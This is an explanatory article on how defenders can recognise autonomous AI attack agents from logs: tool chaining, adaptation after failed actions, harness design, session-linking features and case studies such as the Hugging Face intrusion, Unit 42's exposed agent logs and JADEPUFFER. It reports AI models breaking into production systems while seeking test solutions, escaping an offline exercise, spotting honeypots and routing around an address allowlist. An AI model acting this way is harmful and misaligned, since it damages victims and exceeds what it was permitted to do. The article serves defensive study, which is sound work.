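# Behavioural signatures of autonomous AI cyberattacks: tool chaining, adaptation after failure and verification steps

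## Who or what drives an intrusion, and what a defender can see

A computer intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system, usually followed by further steps towards a goal such as stealing data. For most of computing history, either a person chose those steps one by one or a programmer fixed them in advance. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now choose them too. An attack agent is a language model that receives a goal and a set of tools and chooses its own next steps in an intrusion. This already happens outside the laboratory. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

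Defenders trying to recognise an autonomous AI agent look for behavioural indicators, which are patterns in their records that are more likely with one kind of attacker than another. The main candidates are how the agent chains tools, what it tries after a failure, and how it checks whether a step worked.

### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions pass through similar stages. The attacker studies the target from outside, listing its addresses, services and software (reconnaissance), then gets in through a software flaw or a stolen password. Once inside, the attacker collects more passwords and keys, uses them to log in to other machines on the network (lateral movement), and finally copies the data out.

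Security teams describe these stages using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language models and honeypots (decoy systems built to attract and record attackers), explains ATT&CK's levels. A tactic is an aim, such as reconnaissance. A technique is a method of achieving it, such as scanning for open network ports, and a procedure is the particular command used. The current version dates from 13 October 2026 and has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Older sources count 14 tactics because MITRE split one, Defense Evasion, in two in its April release.

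ATT&CK catalogues attackers' techniques well, but a list of techniques is a poor guide to who used them. The best evidence comes from Guru, Moix and Klein (2026). *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* matches the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity to ATT&CK techniques. The most dangerous operator in the data, an espionage group that Anthropic labels GTG-1002, had Claude carry out long stretches of its intrusions. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk. The group stood out because its system chained techniques together and chose the next one, and ATT&CK had no entry for either behaviour at the time. MITRE added some AI-enabled techniques in October. Anyone looking for agents therefore has to examine how one action follows from another.

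### The agent loop

An attack agent runs on the same loop as an ordinary coding assistant. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It starts with a prompt, which contains the instructions, the goal and a list of available tools. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. The model can't run anything itself, so the software around it, called the harness, executes the request and appends the output to the prompt. The harness then queries the model again with the longer prompt, so the next request can take the new output into account. The loop ends when the model produces a final message.

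Suppose the goal is to get into a web server. The model outputs a request for a list of the server's open services, and the harness runs a scanner. The list includes an old administration page, so the model's next request is to fetch it. The page contains a login form, and the request after that deals with the form. Nobody scripted this sequence, and a different scan result would have changed the second and third steps.

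Every request includes the conversation history, so the prompt keeps growing, but a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. When the history passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. An agent in a long intrusion may therefore be working from a summary of its earlier steps.

Much of an agent's behaviour seems to come from its harness. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide the harness into eight components, including memory, tool interfaces, permission rules and a runtime that handles retries and timeouts. They cite a software benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 completed 2% of 50 tasks in one harness and 12% in another, though the comparison did not equalise computing effort. They conclude that the acting system is the model and harness together. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also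 lists recovery from failures and the decision to stop among the harness's functions.

Logs may not show whether the model or its harness caused an action. If a failed request is repeated thirty seconds later, the model may have requested it again, or the harness may have retried it without calling the model. The number of agents is also hard to infer. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Dev and Nath, 2026) reviews systems built for authorised security testing and identifies two broad designs: a single model that observes, plans and acts, and a team of separate agents that handle planning, reconnaissance and exploitation. Activity that looks like several cooperating intruders could therefore come from one system with one goal.

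### Scripts, agents and skilled people

Bridges and colleagues sort attackers into three tiers. Tier 1 is prescripted bots, which run a fixed sequence at high volume. Tier 2 is autonomous agents, which can reason, use tools and change strategy during the attack. Tier 3 is skilled humans.

Scripts and agents differ most clearly in how they handle unexpected results. A script, like other conventional malware, has only the fallbacks its programmer foresaw, while an agent can read an unfamiliar error message and choose a response to it. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) describes how a fixed attack sequence may carry on against a decoy once it has started, whereas an agent can take signs of deception as a reason to go elsewhere. A skilled human can do that too, so adaptation separates agents from scripts much better than it separates agents from people. Telling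 agents from people is harder, and defenders have to rely on subtler signs such as pace, repetition and style.

Bridges and colleagues proposed the tiers to decide which kind of decoy suits which attacker, and did not test whether anyone can sort real sessions into them. The traffic is also very uneven, with simple scanning scripts accounting for 99.2% of all activity in one honeypot deployment they cite.

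A bigger difficulty is that human attackers also use AI, to varying degrees. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces the shift towards autonomy through 81 papers. Early systems such as PentestGPT could reason about an attack, but a human operator had to run the commands and relay the results. Later ones issue commands and read the output themselves. Guru and colleagues show that real attackers use most of the arrangements between these two. Of their 832 accounts, 69% used Claude to develop capabilities, mostly malware, and only 6.5% used it for lateral movement. A victim of the larger group may see only conventional malware, even though a model wrote it. In GTG-1002, which was near the autonomous end of the range, human operators set the direction, the AI did the reconnaissance and moved through the network, and a person then directed the final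 download of the data.

It is useful to classify intrusions by who or what chooses the next step. In a human-operated intrusion, a person does, even if they use many automated tools or chatbots. Since this can change partway through, as it did with GTG-1002, it probably makes more sense to classify a stage or a session than a whole intrusion.

### Three questions that people run together

A defender needs separate evidence to determine whether an agent is acting, which agent it is, and whether the activity is hostile. Reports of AI attacks tend to treat these as one question.

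In the July intrusion, Hugging Face knew that an agent was acting before it knew which one. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated on 16 July that an autonomous agent framework had run the campaign from end to end, but that the company did not know which model was behind it. It could only guess that the framework was some sort of security-research harness. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own models, trying to find the solutions to a test. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, there was no external adversary.

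OpenAI describes another such accident, in which a misconfiguration let models reach the internet during exercises that the testing company Irregular meant to keep offline.

Calling an intrusion "hostile" can confuse unauthorised access with intent to harm. A victim can usually tell from its own records whether access was authorised, but its logs may not show what the person who started the agent intended. Hugging Face's intruders had no permission to be there and took credentials and private data, so the company had to respond regardless of intent. Legitimate activity can also resemble an attack, because a company's own coding agent reads errors, tries alternatives and checks its work. These behaviours are evidence of an agent but very weak evidence of harm. The value of an alert based on them then depends on the base rate, the share of all sessions that are intrusions.

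*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between *who* is behind an attack and *what* is carrying it out (the model together with its harness).

### Who can see what

Telemetry is the defender's record of activity such as requests, commands, logins and processes. ATT&CK lists types of these records, including command execution, process creation and logon session creation. The records available for a given attack depend on where the observer collects them.

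| Observer | What the observer can record | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Requests, logins, commands and processes on its own systems | Prompts, reasoning, and any tool call that never touches those systems |
| Honeypot owner | The same, on a decoy with no legitimate users, plus whatever the decoy requires a visitor to type | Prompts, reasoning, and activity on real systems |
| Operator of a network proxy | Destinations, times and volumes of traffic, and its content where the proxy decrypts it | Actions inside a machine, and traffic on other routes |
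| Model provider | Prompts, reasoning, tool requests, and the tool output that the harness sends back | The target's own logs, and everything if the attacker runs the model privately |

The victim is in a weaker position than the length of the first row suggests. Bridges and colleagues point out that a single log entry often contains too little information to interpret, and that malicious activity is hard to find among ordinary activity. Pasquini and colleagues call a defender at the target "blind and passive", meaning that the defender can see the effects of an agent's actions but cannot read its conversation or question the model. If an agent spends ten minutes searching the web for a known flaw, the victim's log shows no activity from the agent during that time.

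Victims sometimes get more evidence, mostly by luck. Pasquini and colleagues mention a campaign in which analysts at Palo Alto Networks identified the model and the harness from session logs that the attacker had left exposed. Hugging Face was also lucky. According to the security company HiddenLayer, Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions from its own logs and from agent logs recovered from an outside server that the intruder had used as a base. Studies that use such material have better data than most victims will have.

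Honeypots keep attacks from being buried in legitimate activity, because nobody has a legitimate reason to be on one. Low-interaction honeypots simulate a few services and are cheap and safe, while high-interaction ones are generally real systems and carry more risk. The owner also controls what visitors encounter, and can for example set up a decoy service to require a written explanation before it releases a fake password. However, a honeypot records only the attackers who find it and stay, and some agents can recognise one. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt described the telltale signs, and 19% of the time when it did not.

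A network proxy, a relay through which an organisation routes its traffic, is useful mainly when the harness runs inside that organisation, because the harness's calls to the model then pass through the proxy. *Fingerprinting AI Attacks* (Ballmer, 2026), a security vendor's blog post, lists such calls among the traces worth watching for. If the attacker runs the harness elsewhere, the calls don't pass through the proxy. Decrypting the traffic doesn't expose everything either. In Bolin's account of Codex, OpenAI's servers return the model's reasoning as a readable summary plus an encrypted block.

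That leaves the provider as the only party that normally sees both prompts and reasoning. The evaluation group METR (2026) quoted the chains of thought of the agents that attacked Hugging Face from transcripts of the runs, which no log at the target could have supplied. But a provider doesn't automatically know whose systems its model is accessing. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, a day after Hugging Face's announcement. It took until 20 July for the two companies to find the same stolen credentials in both investigations, along with an OpenAI hostname and a third-party account that the agents had used for storage. If an attacker downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes it for anyone to run, no provider holds a transcript.

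### Why a defender would want to know

There is a reasonable case that defenders need not care much whether a person or an AI drives an intrusion. SANS argues that the techniques in the July intrusion were mundane and that the remedies are the old ones: giving each account as little access as possible, making credentials expire quickly, and watching machine accounts. This seems right for prevention, because a stolen credential gives the same access whoever uses it.

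It is less convincing once an intrusion is under way, because speed changes what a response can achieve. According to OpenAI's report, the intrusion at Hugging Face went from the first code execution on a single worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours, over a weekend. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that agents sharply increase the number of paths an attacker can test and the speed of replacing failed ones. Closing one path may be enough to stop a script, but it delays an agent less, so it is safer to revoke credentials and isolate machines early. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

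The choice of countermeasure also depends on the attacker. Bridges and colleagues think that a decoy driven by a language model is probably wasted on scripts and won't fool skilled people for long, but could keep an agent busy and run up its operator's bill for model use. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) tests a different approach: once an attacker is confirmed, a router sends all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application. A legitimate customer sent there by mistake would get no real service.

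Identifying the models and harnesses used in attacks would help with attribution, but it would not reveal who was responsible. Pasquini and colleagues argue that it would let defenders follow the use of these tools across attacks and over time. According to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, both profit-seeking criminals and espionage groups were using ARTEX, an open-source attack framework from July 2026, by late August, so correctly identifying the harness would not have shown who was behind an attack. Identifying a hosted model gives the victim a company to contact, and that company may hold the account details and the transcript.

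## Tool chaining: how an agent strings commands together

A tool chain is an ordered sequence of tools or commands in which each step uses what the previous one returned. *PentestMCP* (Ezetta and Feng, 2025) records a complete chain from a laboratory test in which Claude Opus 4 had permission to attack a deliberately vulnerable web server. The agent first ran a general scan, which revealed the software on the server. It then ran a vulnerability scanner, looked up one of the reported flaws in a library of ready-made exploits, read the documentation for the exploit it found, and launched that exploit. Most of its requests contained a detail that had appeared only in an earlier result.

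Ezetta and Feng chose their tools to match the playbook that human testers follow, so a human would work in much the same overall order (scan, find a flaw, exploit it), and that order does little to help distinguish an agent from a person. They also note that the agent's choice of which flaw to look up could vary and lead it down a different path. This variation is more useful to a defender than the overall order.

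### Why two runs rarely match

A language model computes probabilities for many possible continuations, and the software running it normally picks among them at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. An agent may therefore respond to the same scan result by fetching a page in one run and trying a password in the next. The two actions return different output, so the runs diverge further.

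Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, give an upper limit on the probability that two runs match. Suppose a run contains L random choices, and each has a probability of at most κ of coming out the same way twice. The probability that two runs agree on every choice is then at most κ^L. If κ is 0.9, this limit is about 12% for 20 choices and 0.5% for 50. A long chain should almost never repeat exactly, even when each choice is quite predictable. They encountered the problem in their own work when two customers re-ran a security scan on unchanged code and got different numbers of findings.

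The largest measurement so far is in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026). Erdem ran four models 100 times each against the same decoy server with the same prompt. At each step the model labelled its current phase, such as reconnaissance or web exploitation, and Erdem counted the distinct sequences of phases. GPT-4o-mini produced 98 distinct sequences in 100 runs, qwen2.5-coder 69 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 48, all at the same temperature. Claude Sonnet 4 produced 28, but this figure isn't comparable because the model ran at a different temperature and a service outage cut short 39 of its runs.

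These models are small and old, and the harness shaped the results. Erdem's prompt listed the phases in order, and the harness told a model to move on if it stayed in one exploitation phase for too long. The count of distinct sequences is also strict, since one extra reconnaissance step makes a new sequence. GPT-4o-mini averaged 24 steps per run, which gave it more chances to vary than Gemini, which averaged 16. Run length can't fully explain the difference, because qwen averaged only 12 steps and still varied more than Gemini.

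*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, describes a less strict way to compare runs. It uses a score based on dynamic time warping, which can align two sequences even if one spends longer on a stage. The score compares the agent's reasoning, which a victim doesn't have access to, but the same alignment should work on a list of commands.

Some habits persisted across Erdem's runs. GPT-4o-mini attacked the file-transfer service first in 82% of its runs, while Claude and Gemini usually started with the web application. When a model succeeded, its first successful exploit typically came at the fourth to sixth step. Defenders probably won't find an exact repeat of an earlier agent session, but they may see a preference for certain opening moves across many sessions.

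Variation also depends on how many decisions the designer leaves to the model. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) compares Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with CHECKMATE, which gives much of the planning to a conventional planning program. Over three attempts at each task, Claude Code failed to solve about a quarter of the tasks every time. The standard deviation of its costs was 45% of the mean, compared with 13% for CHECKMATE. An agent with a rigid planner may therefore look more like a script than an observer would expect from its model.

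Memory also affects chaining, because an agent can only use details that are still in its prompt. In Erdem's experiment, qwen kept its full history, and in 57% of runs it tried a password from one service on another. Claude and Gemini kept only about the last five exchanges and never did this. GPT-4o-mini had the same short memory but ran for longer, and it reused passwords in 49% of runs, so memory can't be the only cause of the difference.

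### What scripts and people repeat

Conventional attack traffic is far more repetitive. *LogPrécis* (2023) reduces each of about 400,000 unique honeypot sessions to a sequence of tactics. Its two datasets contained only 1,259 and 1,673 different sequences, and about a tenth of these covered more than 95% of the sessions. Automated tools presumably produced most of the sessions, although nobody had labelled them as scripted. Erdem's phases and these tactics are different categories applied to different targets, so the two sets of counts support only a qualitative comparison.

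Many of those 400,000 sessions shared a sequence of commands, but they all differed in their exact text, so comparing the full text would miss the repetition. *Measuring and Clustering Network Attackers using Medium-Interaction Honeypots* (2022) deals with this by dropping each command's arguments and keeping only the program's name. It then groups sessions with similar sequences, including some in which a few commands are missing. A script's programmer decides the order and branches of its chain, but file names and addresses can still change each time, and some steps may drop out.

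People probably fall somewhere in between. A person who has learned a few tools well tends to reuse them, often with the same options and saved scripts, but may abandon the routine when a result looks odd. There is much less data on people. Erdem's experiment had no human group, so the idea that people are more habitual than agents rests mostly on common sense and individual cases.

### Improvised code, changing clients and hidden comments

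Models write code quickly, so an agent can write a short program for a single step and never use it again. A person is more likely to adapt a script they already have. On a machine the intruder controls, process records would show an interpreter such as Python running code that matches no known tool. If the agent is attacking a web server from outside, the server's logs would show only requests from a common programming library, which many harmless programs also use. Human attackers also write custom tools, so unfamiliar code is weak evidence on its own.

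An agent may also change clients, the programs that make its requests. A command-line downloader is convenient for looking at one page, a small program is better for fifty requests, and some sites work only in a browser. Each client normally sends its name in a line called the user agent, so a switch is easy to see in a web log. The line is also easy to fake because it can contain any text.

A web page's source can contain comments that a browser doesn't display, and a developer may have left an old password or the address of a test server in one. A model that receives the source reads the comments along with everything else and can use the password or address in its next step.

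Mario Candela, a security researcher, reported a session with several of these traits on a honeypot, a decoy website. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for developers, the honeypot contained fake credentials in its comments, as well as instructions addressed to any language model reading the page. Within hours, it recorded 58 requests over 19 minutes from one exit node of Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. The requests alternated between curl (a command-line client), Python and browser user agents. The visitor extracted the fake credentials and changed strategy partway through, and Candela concluded that it was an AI agent.

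The session shows that these behaviours can occur together and that an ordinary web log can record them. Planted credentials are especially useful for detecting tool chaining because, if a password exists only in one comment, a login attempt with it proves that someone or something read that comment first. The attempt doesn't prove that an AI agent was responsible, since a script can search comments for the word "password" and curious people also read page source.

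One session can't show how often agents or people behave like this. Fifty-eight requests in 19 minutes is about three a minute, which a person could manage. Many people share each Tor exit node, so the requests may have come from more than one visitor, which would also explain the mix of clients. According to daily.dev, Candela identified the visitor from its behaviour, so the session can't serve as independent proof that agents behave this way.

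### Turning a chain into data

To compare thousands of sessions, a defender has to turn each one into numbers. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear method for this, though it was designed for a different problem. In the paper's scenario, a company runs several AI agents, such as customer support or coding agents, and all their traffic passes through one proxy. An outsider plants prompt injections, text written so that a model treats it as an instruction, where those agents will read it. The defender wants to know which hijacked sessions belong to the same attacker's campaign. The method does not distinguish agents from humans.

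The method records each event as a pair, made up of the tool and whether it succeeded or failed. It then counts how often each event occurs, along with each run of two or three consecutive events. It separately counts failure pivots, which pair a tool that failed with the tool that came next. A fixed lookup table assigns each tool to an ATT&CK tactic, which gives a histogram of tactics. Other features describe timing (the number of calls, the gaps between them and the size of the responses) and the writing style of the prompt, measured by counting short strings of characters.

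In the invented logs below, an agent, a script and a person each perform eight actions against the same website. Each uses some of these five tools: *scan*, *fetch* (request a page), *login*, *files* (list or read files) and *code* (run a program written for that step).

| | Agent | Script | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *fetch* the front page: ok | *fetch* the front page: ok | *scan* the site with a favourite scanner: ok |
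| 2 | *fetch* an admin page named in a comment: error | *fetch* the first address on its list: error | *fetch* the front page: ok |
| 3 | *login* with a password from the comment: error | *fetch* the second address: error | *login* with a password from a comment: error |
| 4 | *fetch* the help page on account names: ok | *fetch* the third address: error | *login* with a different account name: error |
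| 5 | *login* with a corrected account name: ok | *login* with the first default password: error | *fetch* the help page on account names: ok |
| 6 | *files*, to list the customer folder: error | *login* with the second: error | *login* with a corrected account name: ok |
| 7 | *code*, to find which folders are readable: ok | *login* with the third: error | *files*, to list the customer folder: error |
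| 8 | *files*, to read from one of them: ok | *login* with the fourth: error | *files*, to list the folder next to it: ok |

The agent's log starts with the pairs (fetch, ok), (fetch, error), (login, error) and (fetch, ok). An eight-event log contains eight single pairs, seven runs of two pairs and six runs of three. The agent's log has seven distinct pairs, because only (fetch, ok) appears twice, and all of its longer runs are distinct. The script has only three distinct pairs: (fetch, ok), (fetch, error) and (login, error).

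The agent pivots after each of its three errors: from *fetch* to *login*, from *login* to *fetch*, and from *files* to *code*. Each pivot changes the tool, for reasons the next section discusses. The script has six pivots because nothing follows its last error. Five return to the same tool, and the sixth comes when the script's list of addresses runs out. The person has three pivots, one of which changes the tool.

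The tactic histogram is cruder because it classifies each action only by the tool's name. If *fetch* counts as reconnaissance, *login* as initial access, *files* as collection and *code* as execution, the agent scores 3, 2, 2 and 1. The program it wrote is counted as execution, even though the agent wrote it to look around.

Park and colleagues compare sessions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of counts have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. For counts of single events and runs of two and three, the similarity is 0.58 between the agent and the person and 0.33 between the agent and the script. The logs are invented, so the exact values mean little, but they fit the earlier point that adaptation separates agents from scripts better than it separates them from people. A defender learns more from several sessions than from one. If the same three visitors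 attacked a second website, the script would work through the same list in the same order, and the person would probably start with the same scanner.

### How well the features link sessions

Park and colleagues tested their method on 2,000 synthetic sessions, most of them generated with GPT-5.5. Harmless work made up 70% of the sessions, isolated attacks 15%, and campaigns of several sessions 15%. Their main measure is AUC, which here is the probability that a random pair of sessions from the same campaign gets a higher similarity score than a random pair from different campaigns. Guessing would give 0.5.

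| Features used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.82 |
| Structure alone (event runs, pivots, tactics) | 0.78 |
| Writing style alone | 0.71 |
| Timing alone | 0.56 |

The order and outcome of tool calls therefore provided most of the signal. Timing was such a weak signal that the calibrated method gave it a weight of zero. Detectors that score one session at a time reached only 0.52 when Park and colleagues adapted them to this task. The method also handled missing data fairly well, still reaching 0.76 when half of all events were randomly deleted.

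Other checks gave weaker results. Among campaigns with the same kind of payload, the AUC fell to 0.60, so much of the headline figure seems to reflect the attackers' goals rather than their methods. In another test, each simulated attacker used two writing styles and shared each style with others. On the hardest pairs, structure alone still reached an AUC of 0.69, while writing style fell well below chance. Runs on two real agent frameworks, OpenClaw and LangGraph, gave 0.70 and 0.66.

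An AUC of 0.82 is also less useful in practice than it sounds. When Park and colleagues ranked the nearly two million possible pairs of sessions, only two of the top 20 belonged to the same campaign. They recommend using the method after other filters to decide what an analyst looks at first, and not using it to block anything automatically.

All these results come from a proxy, which records prompts, tool names and outcomes directly. The victim of an ordinary intrusion doesn't have the prompts, so it can't compute the writing-style features as Park and colleagues define them. It would also have to infer each tool and outcome from its own logs, and some outcomes are ambiguous. For example, a page that loads normally may contain an error message. The 0.78 for structure may therefore not carry over to a victim's logs.

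### A measure of autonomy

The features above describe a single session. Noumi and colleagues propose a measure for many runs of one system, which they intend as a test of whether a security pipeline is really agentic or only scripted. Let P be the plan, meaning the sequence of actions that the system actually took, and let O be everything it observed along the way. Its autonomy is

α = I(P; O) / H(P)

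H(P) is the entropy of the plan, which measures its unpredictability in bits. I(P; O) is the mutual information, the number of those bits that disappear once the observations are known. So α is the share of the plan's unpredictability that the observations explain. A fixed script has no entropy because it has only one plan, and Noumi and colleagues define its α as 0.

Suppose an agent follows each of four plans equally often, so its choice of plan has 2 bits of entropy. If its scan results always narrow the choice to two equally likely plans, the observations account for one bit and chance accounts for the other, so α is 0.5. Noumi and colleagues suggest estimating α from logs by comparing how much the plans vary over repeated runs on one target with how much they vary across different targets.

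The measure works for a script that never changes course, but many scripts have branches. A worm that uses one exploit on Windows machines and another on Linux machines has an α of 1, the highest possible score, because its observations completely determine its plan. Yet a programmer fixed both branches in advance. An agent's random variation lowers its score. α measures responsiveness, and a skilled person would presumably score high as well. Variation between runs on an identical target, which α treats as unexplained, may better distinguish an agent from branching malware, unless the programmer built in randomness.

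α would also be hard to use during an intrusion. In Erdem's 100 runs, GPT-4o-mini produced 98 different phase sequences, which is too little repetition to estimate the entropy reliably, and a victim usually sees only one run. The measure seems better suited to a laboratory that can rerun a captured attack tool than to a security team reading logs. Noumi and colleagues describe their quantitative claims as analytic, so α is still a definition that needs data.

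### What one attacker's exposed logs show

The best record of a chain from a real campaign is the set of exposed session logs mentioned earlier. The attack agent exposed them itself by starting a file server in its operator's home directory. Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of Palo Alto Networks, published an analysis of the logs in July 2026. The operator, a Chinese speaker, ran the DeepSeek model in a harness called Hermes Agent and sent it tasks through Telegram.

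The session that Unit 42 reconstructed took place on 7 May 2026. The agent first picked a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and downloaded public exploit code for it. It found 84 Langflow systems through FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems, and scanned them. One ran a vulnerable version, but the exploit needed a setting that the system didn't have. The agent noted: "Deployments small (84 alive), exploitable probably 0."

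The agent then looked for a better target. It checked how widely ten families of products were deployed and searched GitHub, a site for sharing code, for recent exploits, sorted by popularity. It settled on n8n, a workflow automation tool, because a flaw in it had the maximum severity score and the exploit code had 258 stars on GitHub. FOFA listed 25,209 n8n systems in China. The agent sampled about 100, checked the versions of roughly 40 and found three that were vulnerable. One of these had three web forms, all requiring a login. After rereading the exploit code, the agent concluded that it needed a form that didn't require a login. It scanned more than 50 other systems for one but found none, and the recovered session ends there without a successful break-in.

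These logs show full tool chaining, in which the results of each step guide the next. Deployment counts and the exploit's popularity determined the choice of product, version numbers determined the targets, and the code's requirements determined what to scan for next. The agent improvised less than one might expect, relying mainly on public exploits and existing tools. Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the operator after the initial task, which suggests, but doesn't quite prove, that the agent made these choices itself.

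The same person also ran campaigns by hand, which allows a rare comparison with the agent. These campaigns also began with FOFA searches, followed by custom Python scanners and direct exploitation. They were far more successful, and the operator stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The operator kept trying one Malaysian government target for several days, adjusting the exploit's parameters, whereas the agent gave up on Langflow within a single session. This difference in persistence may not generalise, because it comes from one operator and one recovered agent session.

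The toolkits overlapped because the operator had given the agent a written procedure for searching FOFA with the operator's own script, so the agent's chain reflected a human's habits. Anyone who recognised that script in a log would have identified the operator's toolkit but could not have told from the script whether the operator or the agent was using it.

The targets' records would have shown very little of this chain. The owner of a Langflow system would have seen a scan and perhaps a failed exploit. Most owners of the n8n systems that the agent contacted would have seen a version check or a request for a form. The agent's decision to drop one product and search for another, which connected these events, left no trace on any of the systems.

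## Adaptation after failure

When an agent drops one target for another, neither target's owner can see the decision. Failures inside a single system leave better evidence, because the failed action and whatever follows it usually appear in the same log. Park and colleagues count these failure pivots to compare sessions, but analysts can't tell from a count why an attacker pivots in a particular way.

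### Five responses to a failed action

Suppose an intruder tries a stolen password on a company database, and the server replies that the account can only connect from the internal network. The intruder has roughly five options.

| Response | In this example | Who tends to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical retry | Repeat the same login | Scripts, and harnesses that retry automatically |
| Changed parameter | Try a different account | Scripts working through a list; people and agents acting on the message |
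| Different tool for the same end | Open the same data through a web administration page | Agents, and people who know a suitable tool |
| Different route | Log in to an internal machine and connect from there | Skilled people and agents |
| Giving up | Move to another target | Scripts at the end of their list; people and agents at less predictable points |

Scripts mostly rely on retries and lists because their programmers had to choose the responses in advance. A retry can help when a connection drops, but it can't get around a rule about who may connect. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026), a report from the cloud security company Sysdig, argues that a scripted attacker who meets a missing file or a refused login either stops or uses a hard-coded fallback. Some scripts run the same next step whether or not the last one worked.

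A skilled person can read the message and may see several ways forward, but learning or setting up another tool takes effort, so people often adjust the current one first. They also drop a path when they judge from experience that it is hopeless. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, give the example of an experienced tester who changes approach after five exploits fail. The number is illustrative, and they didn't measure human testers. The human operator in Unit 42's logs kept attacking one government target for days.

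An agent has much the same options as a person, but it can change tools with very little effort because the prompt already lists the available tools and the model can write a new program in seconds. This is why the agent in the invented log changed tools after every error. In the Hugging Face intrusion, according to the security company Elastic, the agent first tried to make a server fetch data from a remote cloud address. A list of permitted addresses blocked this, so the agent switched to reading local files.

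### How an error message becomes a correction

An error message enters the prompt like any other tool output, so it affects the model's next action. In symbols, the model draws that action from

p(aₜ₊₁ | g, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ)

Here g is the goal and instructions, each a is an action and each o is the resulting output. After a failure, oₜ is the error. If the error names a missing file, actions that deal with that problem become more probable. The model doesn't change, so the correction lasts only as long as the relevant text, or a good summary of it, stays in the prompt.

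An extortion campaign that Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER provides some of the most detailed public evidence of adaptation after failure in a real attack. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an attacker who broke into an internet-facing Langflow server and used it to attack a separate production database server, where the attacker encrypted 1,342 configuration records and left a ransom demand. Sysdig could read the attacker's code because all of it passed through the Langflow server, which seems to have been a decoy.

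Several failed attempts returned information that the attacker used. The attacker asked a storage service for JSON and received XML, so its next piece of code handled XML. It later tried to forge a login token with the software's default signing key, but abandoned forgery when the reply indicated that the owner had set a different key. The same process can therefore lead an attacker to fix an attempt or switch to another approach, depending on the information in the error.

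The campaign's best-known failure came with almost no explanation. At 19:34:24 the attacker added a new administrator account to the database behind a configuration service. The service stores passwords as hashes, or scrambled versions, and the attacker had launched a separate program to compute one. A login with the new account failed 12 seconds later. Twelve seconds after that, the attacker tested the service's default password and computed a hash for a simpler password. Nineteen seconds later, it deleted the account and recreated it, this time computing the hash directly in the main program. A login at 19:35:18 succeeded.

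Clark measures 31 seconds from the failed login to the working fix and treats the fix as a diagnosis of the cause. The login probably failed because the separate program returned nothing, which left the stored hash blank. But the fix changed both the password and how the hash was computed, so its success doesn't show which change mattered. An attacker without a firm diagnosis who changed everything suspicious would have left the same record. The XML correction is a less dramatic but clearer example of error feedback.

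Error feedback also depends on the error reaching the model. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark analyses an intrusion of 10 May 2026 in which an apparent agent copied an internal database in under two minutes. Its commands routinely discarded error messages, which Clark interprets as a way to keep clutter out of the prompt. Clark says that every command discarded them, but some commands in the report did not. Discarding errors saves space in the prompt, but the agent loses the details it would need to make a specific correction. It may then move on after a failure much more like a script would.

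### Loops, lost results and dead ends

Agents also fail to adapt in fairly characteristic ways. Deng and colleagues provide the most detailed analysis. They identified 28 penetration-testing systems, of which 10 met their inclusion criteria, and ran five (PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot and Cochise). They tested each with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on three sets of targets: 104 short web challenges, 13 single machines, and a simulated company network of five machines called GOAD.

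Deng and colleagues then took 200 records of failed attempts, 40 from each system. Two researchers independently classified what had gone wrong and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Main problem | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or incorrect command | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Forgetting earlier results | 18% |
| Committing too early to one path | 16% |
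| Poor balance between exploring and exploiting | 12% |
| Failing to connect the stages of an attack | 12% |

The first two rows list gaps in capability. Error feedback alone wasn't always enough for these models. An agent might correctly decide to attack a web form but keep issuing malformed commands. Giving PentestGPT better tool documentation raised its completion rate on the web challenges from 27% to 38%.

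The other four rows cover problems of planning and memory, which made up 58% of the failures and mattered more in longer attacks. Better tools resolved 68% of failures on the web challenges, but 79% of failures on GOAD persisted regardless of tooling. Even with GPT-5, no system took over more than two of GOAD's five machines.

Agents lose information that the harness trims from the prompt, and they can also fail to use text that remains. In a separate test by Deng and colleagues, accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the prompt was 60% full and to 61% when it was 80% full. Forgetting might appear in a victim's log as a second search for a password the agent already has, or as failed logins that the password would have prevented. Agents may also repeat actions that have already succeeded, as happened at Hugging Face.

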